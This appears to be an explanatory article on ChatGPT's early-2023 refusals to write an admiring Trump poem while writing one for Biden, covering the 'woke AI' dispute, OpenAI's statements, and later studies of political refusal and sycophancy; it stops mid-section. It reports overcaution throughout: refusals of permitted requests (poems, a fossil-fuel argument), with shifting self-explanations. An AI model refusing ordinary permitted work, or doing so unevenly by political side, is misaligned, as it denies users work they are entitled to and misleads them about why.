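# ChatGPT's Biden and Trump poems of February 2023 and the "woke AI" complaint

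## What ChatGPT wrote about Biden and Trump, and who could repeat it

ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Around the end of January 2023, some users found that it would write a poem praising President Joe Biden but not one praising his predecessor, Donald Trump. In the best-known version, the user asked for a poem about the "positive attributes" of each man. Guynn (2023) quoted both replies in a USA Today article, *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* ChatGPT declined to write the Trump poem, saying that its programming ruled out anything "partisan, biased or political in nature". For Biden it wrote verses about "a leader with a heart so true". Screenshots spread on Twitter, Elon Musk called the matter a serious concern, and conservative commentators saw it as a case of "woke AI", their label for AI systems that they believe favour progressive views.

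Two requests like these are called paired prompts. They differ only in the person, party or side they name, and testers use them to see whether a model treats both alike. ChatGPT's reply to the Trump request was a refusal, meaning that the model declined the task, whether or not it offered something else. According to Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* (2023), OpenAI researchers had noticed since the launch what they called "refusals" where the model should have answered, and the Trump poem was the most discussed.

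### How ChatGPT produced an answer

ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, a large language model that OpenAI built in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. For example, a model that has read many Christian prayers learns that "heaven" follows "Our Father Who art in" (Levin 2023, *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"*). Most of the text comes from the internet. For GPT-3, an earlier model, OpenAI gave web pages gathered in bulk a weight of 60% and a more selective set of web text 22%, with books and Wikipedia making up the rest, according to *The politics of AI*, a May 2023 Brookings commentary by Jeremy Baum and John Villasenor.

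After pre-training, a model will produce abuse as readily as recipes because its training text contains both. The second stage, fine-tuning, adjusts the model using example answers and human ratings. OpenAI hired people to converse with the model and grade its replies, and the model learned which kinds of reply they would rate highly. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Guynn that this training led ChatGPT to sidestep politically charged topics. The raters could grade only a sample of replies, so the model had to generalise from those to every other request, and Semafor wrote that computers sometimes learn the wrong thing.

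The same prompt can also produce different answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the program picks one partly at random. If "I'm sorry" and a first line of verse are both likely openings, the user may get either a refusal or a poem. Baum and Villasenor always got "June" when they asked which month follows May, but they got different poems when they repeatedly asked for one about the same famous person. Answers to some political questions also varied. GPT-4, a newer model available to paying users, sometimes supported the statement that prosecutors should pursue low-level offences such as shoplifting, and sometimes did not. Small changes in wording can change the answer, and so can what the user typed earlier in the conversation. OpenAI was also modifying ChatGPT during these months. A tester who failed to reproduce a screenshot therefore could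 not tell from one try which of these factors was responsible.

### The repeat attempts

The two responses were circulating before the tweet that made them famous. On 31 January the fact-checking site Snopes published an article by Jordan Liles reporting that ChatGPT had declined a poem "admiring" Trump and written one for Biden. CIMPLE Explorer (2023), a database of fact checks, lists the verdict on the claim as "credible". The same day Henry Brechter, managing editor of AllSides, a site that rates the political lean of news outlets, opened a new OpenAI account and immediately made both requests, which he or a colleague had seen on Twitter. AllSides' *Biased AI?* reports the same outcome. Because the account was new, the result can't be explained by earlier messages that steered the model, which a screenshot can hide.

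The "positive attributes" wording comes from a different tweet, posted on the morning of Wednesday 1 February. Two days later, Semafor put its views at 29 million. The Daily Beast's *Why 'Woke' Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields* identifies the poster only as "one former GOP worker". Fox News credits the "admiring" version to the Twitter user Echo Chamber. The Fox host Laura Ingraham later showed an "admiring" pair on air. The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Laura Ingraham Claims ChatGPT Has Anti-Trump Bias* quotes the refusal from her programme, and it matches Echo Chamber's word for word. She was probably showing the same screenshot, so her broadcast should not count as another test.

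By 3 February, *I asked ChatGPT to write a poem on Narendra Modi* (Thapa, 2023), an article on the Indian site DailyO, had reported that ChatGPT had "fixed the problem". It printed the end of a Trump poem, which called his legacy "a subject of debate". But the article describes poems "on" political leaders and mentions no request for admiration. ChatGPT also wrote them for Modi, Vladimir Putin and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. People who asked for admiration still met refusals. Fox Business' *ChatGPT 'woke bias'* reported one about a week later, and *ChatGPT or Chat SOS?*, in The College Fix, an American site that covers universities, reported another after 17 February.

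Ordinary users also reported their attempts in two threads on OpenAI's developer forum. In the undated thread *Political Bias in ChatGPT*, someone asked for poems "praising" each man and got only the one about Biden. In *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, a user got the refusal that USA Today had described and pointed out that a poem is fiction. ChatGPT then offered a poem praising Trump.

| Date (2023) | Tester | Wording | Trump | Biden |
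|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Snopes | "admiring" | Refused | Written |
| 31 January | AllSides | "admiring" | Refused | Written |
| 3 February | Thapa | poem "on" | Written | Not reported |
| About 11 February | Fox Business | "admiring" | Refused, with offer of an objective poem | Written |
| Undated | User in *Political Bias in ChatGPT* | "praising" | Refused | Written |
| Undated, after the USA Today article | User in *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* | Not given | Refused, then offered after a follow-up | Not reported |
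| After 17 February | The College Fix | "admiring" | Refused | Written |
| Mid-April | Brookings | poem "about" | Refused | Written |
| Early May | Brookings | poem "about" | Written | Not reported |
| June | Levin, using GPT-4 | Not given | Written | Not reported |

Wording explains part of this pattern. The Daily Beast noted that some commentators easily got a Trump poem after slightly rephrasing the request. But wording cannot explain all of it, because a neutral request produced a Trump poem on 3 February and a refusal in mid-April. A single fix in the first days of February would not explain the April refusal either. Either OpenAI changed the model more than once, or the outcome was partly random throughout, or both.

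The reasons given in the refusals varied even more than the outcomes. Some refusals concerned Trump. AllSides received a reply about people "associated with divisive and controversial actions or statements", while the reply to the forum user who asked for praise said the request would promote "hate speech". Levin reproduces a screenshot, posted by Delian Asparouhov on 31 January, in which ChatGPT answered a follow-up question by stating that Trump was "widely associated with hate speech". Others concerned only ChatGPT. The refusal posted by Echo Chamber cited ChatGPT's lack of "opinions or feelings about any specific person", and the one Fox Business received included a line about having no political bias.

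The general reasons would also rule out a Biden poem. The College Fix reported that ChatGPT declined, saying it could not admire or criticise "any political figure or any individual for that matter", and less than a minute later wrote five admiring stanzas about Biden. The Trump-specific reasons at least fit the behaviour, though AllSides objected that Biden, then under investigation over classified documents, had controversies of his own. Levin gives the hate-speech answer too much weight by treating it as a clue to the real cause. ChatGPT generated its explanations word by word, just as it generated the poems, and they changed from one test to the next, so they are poor evidence of what caused its responses.

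### Stories, songs and jokes

In January, the month before the poems, the conservative magazine National Review published several similar examples in *ChatGPT Goes Woke*, by its writer Nate Hochman. When he asked for a story in which Trump beats Biden in the 2020 election, ChatGPT refused under the heading "False Election Narrative Prohibited". It then wrote him a story in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump, although that did not happen either. It declined to write a story about how Trump lost because of voter fraud, but wrote one about how Stacey Abrams lost the 2018 race for governor of Georgia because of voter suppression.

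These requests differ in more than the names. Fraud claims about 2020 were an active subject of misinformation, unlike an imaginary Clinton presidency, and fraud and suppression are separate allegations. The requests about corruption are Hochman's best-matched pair. ChatGPT refused to write a story about how Joe Biden is corrupt, partly because he "is a public figure", but wrote the story about Trump, who is also a public figure.

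Hochman was partly checking other people's work. His Clinton story repeated a result that another user had already posted, and his Trump refusal followed a tweet by Tim Meads of the Daily Wire. Accounts of that tweet differ on what Meads asked for. Fox News describes a presidential debate between Biden and Trump, dot.LA's *Are ChatGPT and Other AI Apps Politically Biased?* describes a presidential race between them, and Hochman describes a story about Trump winning the 2020 election. Because the model is so sensitive to phrasing, a reader who tries to repeat the test from a news report may be running a different one.

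The journalist August Takala assembled another set in early February. According to The Daily Declaration's *Superwoke ChatGPT Busted for Bias*, ChatGPT wrote a hymn to the Democratic Party but refused to write one to the Republicans. It wrote admiring songs about Fidel Castro and Xi Jinping, but not about the Republican senator Ted Cruz or the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. It joked about overweight Americans but declined to joke about Ethiopians, saying that would be "culturally insensitive". The Daily Beast also mentioned the Cruz and Castro songs as an example surfacing online, but did not test the prompts itself, so the evidence for Takala's pairs rests on his screenshots. Another pair, which dot.LA relays from the technology site BGR, similarly rests on the report of BGR's Andy Meek, who got a poem about Biden's son Hunter but none about the Republican congresswoman Marjorie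 Taylor Greene. That pair is also loosely matched, since Hunter Biden is not a legislator.

Where someone did try again, the results were mixed:

- Kurt Mahlburg, who wrote the Daily Declaration article, had posted a request for jokes about Biden and Trump on 1 February as confirmation of bias. When he asked again some days later, ChatGPT refused both with identical disclaimers.
- Fox Business confirmed a refusal to argue for fossil fuels. It could not reproduce an answer about the definition of a woman that the Daily Mail had printed; ChatGPT gave it "an adult human female" instead.
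- The New York Post met a refusal when it asked for a story about Hunter Biden in the paper's own style. After it contacted OpenAI for comment, the same prompt produced an essay.

The Post took its second result as a correction by OpenAI. That may be right, but a second try can produce a different result even if the model hasn't changed. The College Fix also asked for a pair of poems, one for gun control and one against. ChatGPT wrote the poem in favour, but wrote one about freedom instead of the poem against.

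### What one pair of replies can establish

A screenshot, if genuine and complete, proves that ChatGPT produced the output. Snopes, AllSides and others repeated the result, which almost rules out forgery of the poem pair. Their repeats also help to check, roughly, whether chance alone could explain it. Suppose ChatGPT refused both requests at the same rate, *p*. A tester would then get a Biden poem and a Trump refusal with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one in four. With millions of users, that would be enough to fill Twitter with screenshots. But six testers in the table report both halves of a pair, and all six got a Biden poem and a Trump refusal. If their tries were independent, equal treatment would produce six such results at most once in 4,096 times.

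The true figure is less impressive. Somebody who received two poems had little to write about, so the published tests are not a fair sample of all the tests people ran. They may not be fully independent either, because the Biden poem in Fox Business opens with the same lines about "a leader with a heart of gold" that Ingraham showed on air, and two separately generated poems would be unlikely to share them. Even so, none of these testers reported the reverse result, and several had set out to check a claim they had only seen on Twitter. Most likely, ChatGPT did refuse to write admiring poems about Trump more often than about Biden in the first months of 2023. The tests don't establish how much more often, since a model that refused Trump six times in ten could have produced the six pairs in which Biden got a poem and Trump did not, as could one that refused him every time.

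A later dispute shows that a single try can easily mislead in either direction. At a House subcommittee hearing on AI and free speech, Greg Lukianoff of the free-speech group FIRE testified that ChatGPT had refused to write a poem about why Representative Jim Jordan was the best politician in the country. Techdirt's *Congressional Witness Claims ChatGPT Won't Write Poems Praising Jim Jordan* reports that the site made the same request and got the poem at once. Seven minutes after the testimony, Stacey Plaskett, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, offered another such poem for the record. The poems proved that ChatGPT would praise Jordan, but Lukianoff's staff could still have met a refusal.

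The screenshots are even weaker evidence of why ChatGPT refused to write the Trump poem. The refusal would look the same if an OpenAI employee had written a rule against such a poem, if raters had marked down flattering answers about Trump, or if the model had learned to associate his name with the abuse that appears around it online.

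## The accusation of deliberate bias and OpenAI's answer

On 7 December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's launch, the British opinion site UnHerd (2022) called the chatbot's claims to neutrality misleading, though it left open whether any bias was "inadvertent or otherwise". Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later cut ties with it, was less cautious when he replied to a tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 16 December. He wrote that the danger of training AI "to be woke – in other words, lie – is deadly", Fortune (2023) reported. About a week later Alex Epstein, author of *The Moral Case for Fossil Fuels*, posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT refused to argue for using more fossil fuels. According to The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, Musk responded: "There is great danger in training an AI to lie."

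Guynn traces the "woke" accusation to Nate Hochman's January article in National Review, but Musk was already using the word in December. Hochman added a set of paired prompts and encouraged readers to try them and share the results.

The poems then became the complaint's best-known example. Musk's whole comment on them was "It is a serious concern." When another tweet reported that ChatGPT would not condone a racial slur even to save millions of people from a nuclear bomb, he replied "Concerning", according to The Daily Beast. Around 11 February he called the chatbot's reported bias "extremely concerning", Fox Business reported. In none of these remarks did he accuse anyone of biasing ChatGPT deliberately. The December tweets come much closer to that accusation because they refer to training, which people do to a model.

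### Two charges

Semafor distinguished two allegations that critics often conflated. The first is that OpenAI's employees deliberately made ChatGPT refuse politically sensitive requests. The second is that they programmed it to give left-leaning answers, for example on affirmative action and transgender rights. ChatGPT's refusal to write the Trump poem is mainly relevant to the first.

The commentator Alexander Zubatov made that first charge, telling Semafor that some of ChatGPT's disclaimers seemed "hard coded", meaning that engineers had written them into the program, and that someone had "their thumb on the scale". For the poem, at least, ChatGPT probably did not use a single fixed disclaimer, because testers received refusals with quite different wording and reasons.

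Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, tweeted on 28 December that ChatGPT was "a woke parrot". He then told The College Fix that the original version had been more neutral, but that OpenAI "deliberately retrained it to hew to left-wing ideology". The only evidence in the article is that ChatGPT once refused to argue for fossil fuels.

Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, made a milder criticism in his interview with Guynn. He accepted that no AI system can be politically neutral but thought that OpenAI had "overcorrected". The company had reason to be careful, because Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay in 2016 after it began posting racial slurs on Twitter. On this view, OpenAI employees trying to prevent abuse could still have made the system, in Denton's words, "favor the left perspective".

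Hochman, in National Review, wrote of a "built-in ideological bias" in ChatGPT. He saw it as an extension of the campaigns against misinformation on social media, which in his view often suppressed dissent from progressive opinion. He was unsure whether ChatGPT had been biased from the start or OpenAI had changed it. Hot Air's *MSNBC denies ChatGPT's wokeness* (2023), a post on a conservative blog, agreed with the sceptics that the bot holds no opinions, but attributed the left-wing bias to people.

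Many of these critics were more concerned about search than about poems. Hochman thought that ChatGPT's detailed answers could make search engines like Google obsolete, and Denton asked what would happen if a chatbot replaced both Google and Wikipedia. The blog Chicago Boyz argued that because ChatGPT returns a single answer instead of several links, it is easier to promote one narrative and readers are less likely to come across anything that contradicts it. Semafor thought the worry understandable but premature, because ChatGPT invented so many facts, including four imaginary record holders for crossing the English Channel on foot, that its answers were politically "about as consequential as a Magic 8 Ball". This argument would hold only as long as chatbots remained unreliable.

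### Vice's reply and Hochman's rejoinder

The best-known reply was Matthew Gault's Vice article, *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone ‘Woke’*. Gault argued that conservatives were seeing the result of years of research into a different problem, the prejudice against minorities that systems absorb when trained on people's online conversations. Reducing that harm "means blocking some outputs". Arthur Holland Michel of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs told him that the evidence was anecdotal, because users of an open-ended system can pick out whichever replies confirm their beliefs. Michel also worried that the dispute would distract from facial recognition, where errors had led police to innocent Black men.

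Others objected to the word "woke". Mark Riedl, the Georgia Tech professor, told Guynn that ChatGPT cannot care about political issues. Tanya Goodin, an AI ethicist, told The Daily Beast that the label gives the software "a suggestion of sentience". These are fair corrections, but they don't answer the accusation of deliberate bias, since Hot Air and Domingos were blaming people rather than the software. Nathan Robinson, editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, defended ChatGPT's answers: "it's not that ChatGPT is left-wing, it's that you are wrong."

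Hochman quoted Robinson's line in a second article for National Review, published the same day as Gault's. He accused Gault of mocking the idea of bias while admitting that it existed. Hochman paraphrased Gault as saying that the system had been biased against the good guys and that developers were now biasing it against the bad ones. He also denied that the excluded opinions were fringe. ChatGPT stated that "transgender women are women", but in a Pew poll of May 2022, 60% of Americans said that sex assigned at birth determines whether a person is a man or a woman, up from 54% in 2017. Hochman agreed with Gault that AI systems cannot be neutral on values, and concluded that the public should openly debate which values go into them.

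A majority in a poll does not make an answer correct, but it does weaken the case for treating the question as closed. Robinson's defence may work for claims about vaccines or election fraud, where ChatGPT could be right and its critics wrong, but a request for an admiring poem contains no claim that could be wrong. Any reason for refusing to write one about Trump must also explain why ChatGPT wrote one about Biden.

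The two sides were closer than they sounded, since Hochman and Gault were largely arguing about whether the bias was justified. Neither had shown how it got there. Os Keyes, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington whom Gault interviewed, also said that building any system involves political choices. Keyes thought the choice here was apparently "not the far-right", but did not know whether the replies were ChatGPT's "raw" output or whether developers had stepped in to prevent another Tay.

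Flux (2023), an online magazine, questioned the critics' motives instead. It described an earlier accusation of anti-conservative bias at Facebook as "ref-working", a tactic it said conservatives had used on the news media for decades, and argued that Facebook then spent years appeasing them. The critics' motives don't affect whether ChatGPT treated the two requests differently, but they matter when interpreting what OpenAI said next, because a company under pressure may concede a point to end an argument.

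### OpenAI's account

Altman had started answering in December, when he told Epstein that the fossil-fuel refusal was "unintended" and that getting such things right would take time and more research, according to Chicago Boyz. Elsewhere he wrote that much of what looked like censorship was an attempt to stop ChatGPT "from making up random facts", The College Fix reported. That might explain a refusal to narrate an election that never happened, but it is a poor explanation for refusing to praise someone.

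On 1 February, the day the poem tweet went viral, Altman acknowledged "shortcomings around bias". He said OpenAI was working to make the default settings "more neutral" and to let users adjust the system's behaviour within broad limits, which he called "harder than it sounds". Two days later, people at OpenAI told Semafor that they could not explain why ChatGPT refused some questions, including the one about Trump. Semafor's reporter was also assured that OpenAI had never created any training or rule specifically to avoid discussing him.

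OpenAI gave its fullest answer on 16 February in *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). It conceded that many of the complaints about biased and offensive outputs were valid, and that ChatGPT sometimes "refuses outputs that it shouldn't". It compared building the model to training a dog, and said the reviewers who rated ChatGPT's answers worked from guidelines covering only a few broad categories. OpenAI said it explicitly instructed reviewers in these guidelines not to favour any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features".

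OpenAI's post never mentions the poems. The closest it comes is OpenAI's promise to give reviewers clearer instructions about "controversial figures and themes", which suggests that the company thought its existing instructions on them were inadequate.

With the post OpenAI published part of the guidelines, a three-page document titled *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*. It did not release the rest. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, a trade publication, the company said it wanted to share its guidelines openly but had to consider the risk of users "gaming" the system. The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules* reproduced the main provisions:

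- ChatGPT should not produce certain "inappropriate content", such as hate speech, harassment and "content attempting to influence the political process".
- When a user asks for an argument for some position, it should generally comply unless the request is inflammatory or dangerous. That exception covers ideas, actions or crimes that led to massive loss of life, such as genocide and slavery.
- On controversial topics it should offer to describe the views of people and movements. It should not side with a political party or judge one group as good or bad.

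A reviewer could have used these rules to justify either response to the Trump request. ChatGPT should have written the poem if a poem of praise resembles an argument for a position, and declined if it amounts to taking sides or to political influence. Either reading applies equally to Biden, so nothing in the published pages calls for writing one poem and refusing the other. The difference must have come from how reviewers applied the rules, how the model generalised from their ratings, or instructions that OpenAI did not publish.

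In March, just after Musk confirmed that he was planning a rival chatbot, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further than Altman had. He told The Information, a technology news site, "We made a mistake", and said that OpenAI did not want an AI "biased in any particular direction". The site presented the mistake as slowness in letting users customise ChatGPT. A longer quotation in Business Today's *Open AI co-founder responds to Elon Musk slamming ChatGPT* (2023) shows that he also meant that the system "did not reflect the values we intended to be in there" and that OpenAI had been too slow to address it.

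He repeated the admission at the South by Southwest festival in Austin that month, but reporters quoted him differently. Business Insider's *At SXSW, OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman tried to quell misinformation fears* (2023) quotes him as saying that OpenAI wanted to treat "all mainstream sites equally", which would refer to sources of information. NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site, printed "sides" instead of "sites", which fits better with the interview and the political criticism he was answering. Both versions end with "people were right to criticize us".

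### The fossil-fuel refusal

One item in OpenAI's guidelines for its reviewers can be compared directly with what ChatGPT did. Under this item, if a user asks for "an argument for using more fossil fuels", ChatGPT should provide it "without qualifiers".

ChatGPT had done roughly that early in December 2022. According to The Post Millennial, Epstein posted an answer from those weeks in which ChatGPT argued the case and even disputed the human role in climate change. ChatGPT also gave Fox News a list of ten benefits that month, with a caveat about pollution. But around 23 December, Epstein asked for ten paragraphs on using more fossil fuels "to increase human happiness", and ChatGPT replied that this went "against my programming".

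Epstein took the refusal for a new policy. Chicago Boyz thought the word "programming" pointed to human involvement, but when its blogger entered the same prompt a couple of days later, ChatGPT wrote "a pretty decent essay" in favour of fossil fuels, which an absolute ban would have blocked. The blogger did not save the text. Chicago Boyz's follow-up after 31 December, *ChatGPT and Fossil Fuels*, reported that the prompt had produced a refusal citing "scientific consensus". Fox Business and Fox News both got refusals in February.

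The blogger Tim Boucher tried the example on 17 February, the day after OpenAI published it. Boucher (2023) wrote that ChatGPT's response gave him arguments, but began with a statement that it could not take a position and ended with a warning about pollution, climate change and health. He considered both to be qualifiers.

So ChatGPT was not following OpenAI's written instruction, at least on this topic. How much that helps OpenAI depends on when the instruction was written. Boucher found it odd that the guidelines were dated July 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. But in *‘I can’t answer that’*, a report for Fortune, Kopytoff (2023) explains that OpenAI updated them in December, using what it had learned from the launch.

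OpenAI probably added the fossil-fuel example in that update. The document's description of what "a user asked" for matches Epstein's prompt almost exactly, and Epstein had addressed his complaint to Altman by name. However, Kopytoff does not report which lines changed, and an earlier tester could have made a similar request.

If the example was new, it shows what OpenAI wanted after the complaint, but not what reviewers had been told when they rated the answers that produced the refusal. The later failures are more informative, because users were still getting refusals that OpenAI had publicly disowned weeks after the December update. Changing the guidelines does not change ChatGPT until reviewers rate new answers and OpenAI retrains the model on them. The continued refusals make it more believable that the Trump refusal was also unintended, though they could also have continued because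 OpenAI gave the problem low priority.

### How ratings could produce the Trump refusal

Several explanations at the time pointed to the pre-training text. Experts told The Washington Times (2023) that academic publications and news articles could explain some of the leftward drift. Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, told The Daily Beast that the internet over-represents present-day attitudes because fewer digital documents survive from earlier decades. Both ideas address Semafor's second charge, that the answers lean left, but don't explain why ChatGPT would decline to write a poem.

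Semafor offered a possible explanation for ChatGPT's refusal to write the Trump poem. Reviewers would have marked down inflammatory answers on any subject. A low rating does not include a reason, so the model has to learn from what the low-rated answers had in common. Much of the abusive text on the internet concerns Trump. If his name was a good enough predictor of abuse, ChatGPT could have learned to avoid requests that contained it, even if no reviewer had objected to a polite poem about him.

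Hochman's results do not fit this version well. ChatGPT readily wrote him a story about Trump's corruption, so Trump's name alone did not trigger a refusal. Levin's more specific account fits better. He argues that on far-right forums, slurs and threats appear alongside hero-worship of Trump and links to mainstream conservative sites. Far-left writers rarely post such openly toxic language on the public web, and those who do are not usually praising Biden. A model trained to avoid toxicity would therefore learn to avoid praise of Trump, along with some ordinary conservative opinions, but not praise of Biden.

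Levin's account remains a conjecture. He gives no figures for how often praise of either man appears near abuse, and he relies partly on ChatGPT's own unreliable explanation of its refusal. The Manhattan Institute (2023), a conservative think tank, published work by the researcher David Rozado in which ChatGPT flagged negative comments as hateful when they were about some demographic groups but not others. If the standard for hatefulness was uneven, the lopsidedness could have come from choices made during fine-tuning rather than from patterns on the web. A later study by Rozado, described in *How Chatbots became Political*, found that AI models clustered left of centre after fine-tuning. This makes fine-tuning a plausible source of the lopsidedness, but it doesn't show whether the cause was a reviewer's preferences or a model's faulty generalisation.

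Levin thinks reviewers could hardly have indoctrinated ChatGPT. He describes most of them as Kenyan contractors, some earning as little as $1.32 an hour, who were struggling to keep it from endorsing atrocities. But a reviewer with no political theory could still give a flattering poem about Trump a low score out of distaste. OpenAI called its reviewers "an additional source of potential bias" when it promised to publish demographic information about them.

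### How far OpenAI's word goes

OpenAI had an obvious interest in denying that it had rigged ChatGPT against half of its American market, so its admissions deserve more weight than its denials. Altman and Brockman both acknowledged that ChatGPT had a bias problem, and OpenAI wrote in its February post that many complaints were valid, when it could have dismissed the screenshots as cherry-picked. Flux's point about appeasement applies here, since conceding a fault could also calm critics. But the admissions match what outside testers had already found.

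Most of the evidence about intent is OpenAI's own word. The assurance Semafor reported came from unnamed sources and ruled out only training or a rule aimed specifically at Trump. It would still be true if a general rule against political content had affected him more, or if reviewers had scored him more harshly without being told to. The guidelines are better evidence because they are a working document, but OpenAI chose which part to release and had revised it after the complaints began.

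The reviewers' ratings would be stronger evidence of where the bias came from. If reviewers had seen admiring answers about both men and consistently marked down the ones about Trump, the bias came from them. If they had scored the two alike, or had never seen such answers, the more likely cause would be the way the model generalised. OpenAI could also have run both prompts many times on the model before and after fine-tuning to see when the gap appeared. Its February post included neither the ratings nor such a comparison.

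## Systematic tests of how models treat politicians, 2023 to 2026

A chatbot that refused half of all requests for admiring poems at random would still give a quarter of the users who tried both names a Biden poem and a Trump refusal, and another quarter the reverse. A useful test therefore has to measure the refusal rate for each name over many tries, more than most people would make by hand. If the true rate is 50% for both names, the measured gap between them has a standard error of about 22 percentage points with ten tries each, from √(0.25/10 + 0.25/10), and about 7 points with a hundred tries each. A tester needs 200 tries per name for a real gap of ten points to be twice the standard error.

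### Limericks and poem templates

Two weeks after the poem tweet, Robert McGee, an accounting professor at Fayetteville State University, finished one of the 2023 studies closest to the poems, a paper based on 80 limericks. *Is Chat Gpt Biased Against Conservatives?* (McGee 2023) concluded that ChatGPT was, at least in some cases, biased in favour of liberal politicians. According to the blog post *ChatGPT Hobbyists*, he asked for "an Irish Limerick" using the name of each of 14 people and judged for himself whether each result was positive, negative or neutral. All ten limericks about Trump were negative and all ten about Biden were positive.

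If tone had nothing to do with the name, ten positive and ten negative limericks would divide this way by chance only once in 184,756 times. But McGee noticed the pattern first and then enlarged the sample, so he may have tested his hypothesis partly on the limericks that suggested it. His choice of people is a bigger problem. As *ChatGPT Hobbyists* points out, his liberals were mostly politicians, while his conservatives were mostly pundits and entertainers. All five limericks about one of the conservatives, the television host Greg Gutfeld, were positive. McGee therefore had good evidence that ChatGPT treated Trump and Biden differently, but much weaker evidence about conservatives and liberals in general.

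He also measured tone rather than refusals. His prompt did not ask for praise, and ChatGPT wrote at least ten limericks about Trump. This is consistent with the informal tests, which suggested that the wording of the prompt mattered.

In June, Reuter and Schulze (2023), two researchers at Michigan State University, tested ChatGPT with almost the same request as the viral tweet. For *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, they asked it to list the 100 most notable American political figures and their parties. They put the names into templates such as "Write me a poem in praise of FIGURE", along with neutral, critical and violent versions and questions about statues. They give the total as 700 prompts, although the eight templates they list would make 800. They added 985 questions from Quora and 21 prompts from a New York Post article about bias, and labelled all 1,706 replies by hand.

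ChatGPT complied with 1,060 of these prompts, or 62%. Reuter and Schulze counted the rest as refusals, including 215 replies in which ChatGPT answered a more acceptable question than the one they had asked. ChatGPT's offer to Fox Business of an "objective" poem about Trump would probably count as this kind of refusal.

This dataset could have largely settled whether ChatGPT refused to praise Republicans more often than Democrats. But Reuter and Schulze did not publish refusal rates by party or template, because they aimed to train a program to predict refusals from the prompt alone. Their best version was right 76% of the time. They reported that changing only the name could turn compliance into refusal, and that most of the biases the Post had alleged also appeared in their tests. The word "trump" was one of the strongest predictors of refusal in a separate set of 10,000 Quora questions.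 They could not tell whether ChatGPT was avoiding controversial people or whether such people attract questions that it would refuse anyway. Their data are public, so someone could still calculate the missing rates.

### Praise and criticism in 18 models

In October 2024, Potter, Lai and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Hidden Persuaders*. On each of 45 topics, they asked 18 models three questions about Biden's policies and the same three about Trump's: what the policies were, what good they did and what harm they did. They put every question to every model ten times, which produced 48,600 replies.

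| Question | Refusals for Biden | Refusals for Trump |
|---|---|---|
| What the policies are | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Positive impacts | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Negative impacts | 35.6% | 16.9% |

The question about positive impacts is closest to the poems, and its gap is only about five points. If refusals were independent and every model matched these averages, someone who asked once about each man would get an answer about Biden and a refusal about Trump 18% of the time, and the reverse 12% of the time. For negative impacts, they would get criticism of Trump alone 30% of the time and criticism of Biden alone 11% of the time. So by 2024 the larger asymmetry was in whom models would criticise. Nate Hochman's pair of corruption stories from January 2023 had differed in the same direction.

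Potter and colleagues noticed that their software for detecting refusals flagged replies about Trump too readily, so they replaced both names with letters before running it. The models also wrote longer answers about the benefits of Biden's policies (170 words on average, against 147 for Trump's) and about the harms of Trump's (165 against 144). Some of the difference in length could reflect differences between the policies themselves. That is a poor explanation for the refusals, because a model with less to report about the harms of Biden's policies could give a shorter list instead of declining.

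Such a lean may come partly from fine-tuning. For three of the models, Potter and colleagues could also test the base version, which has gone through pre-training but not fine-tuning. On questions about positive impacts, fine-tuning more than doubled the gap in how favourable the answers sounded, from 0.070 to 0.159.

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model rates a text. Across ten models and 37 languages, texts by far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts by social democrats, and fine-tuning hardly changed this. This is compatible with Potter and colleagues' finding, despite appearing to contradict it, because perplexity concerns text that other people wrote, while models learn to refuse mainly in fine-tuning. Potter and colleagues' result supports the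 idea that fine-tuning produced the Trump refusal, but it doesn't test this on ChatGPT, since the base models they used came from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba.

### Questionnaires and the person asking

Potter and colleagues also had each model vote in a simulated election 100 times, with a prompt designed to get past refusals. Sixteen of the 18 chose Biden every time. Researchers often study political bias in models in a similar way, by giving them opinion questionnaires such as the Political Compass Test. Fabio Motoki and two colleagues did this with ChatGPT in 2023 and, like several other teams, found a lean to the left.

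Such results do not show that models treat politicians unequally. A model could pick left-wing answers when it has to choose and still write an admiring poem about anyone, or have no measurable lean and still refuse to praise one side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests cover only a small part of everyday use and miss the bias that appears in realistic conversations.

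Models' answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models to three questionnaires. On 500 strongly partisan survey questions, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. That figure fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican" and rose to 85–93% when it began "As a progressive Democrat".

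When the asker gave no introduction, the models reported 75% of the time that the asker wanted the Democratic answer, and they usually described the asker as a researcher or pollster. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the lean under ordinary test conditions is real. They conclude that it arises partly because the models adapt their answers to a presumed academic, so a single score cannot predict how a model will treat a conservative user.

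Accommodating users' politics does not explain the Trump refusals. A request for a poem admiring Trump strongly hints at the user's politics, and a chatbot that only accommodated users would have written it. Accommodation does make paired prompts harder to interpret, because changing the politician also changes who is likely to be asking, and a model that gives each side what it wants would look even-handed.

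### How Anthropic and OpenAI score replies

OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests in late 2025, a few months after a US executive order against "woke" AI in government (mentioned in Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025). Both tests use an AI model to grade the replies, but only Anthropic's compares the two replies in a pair.

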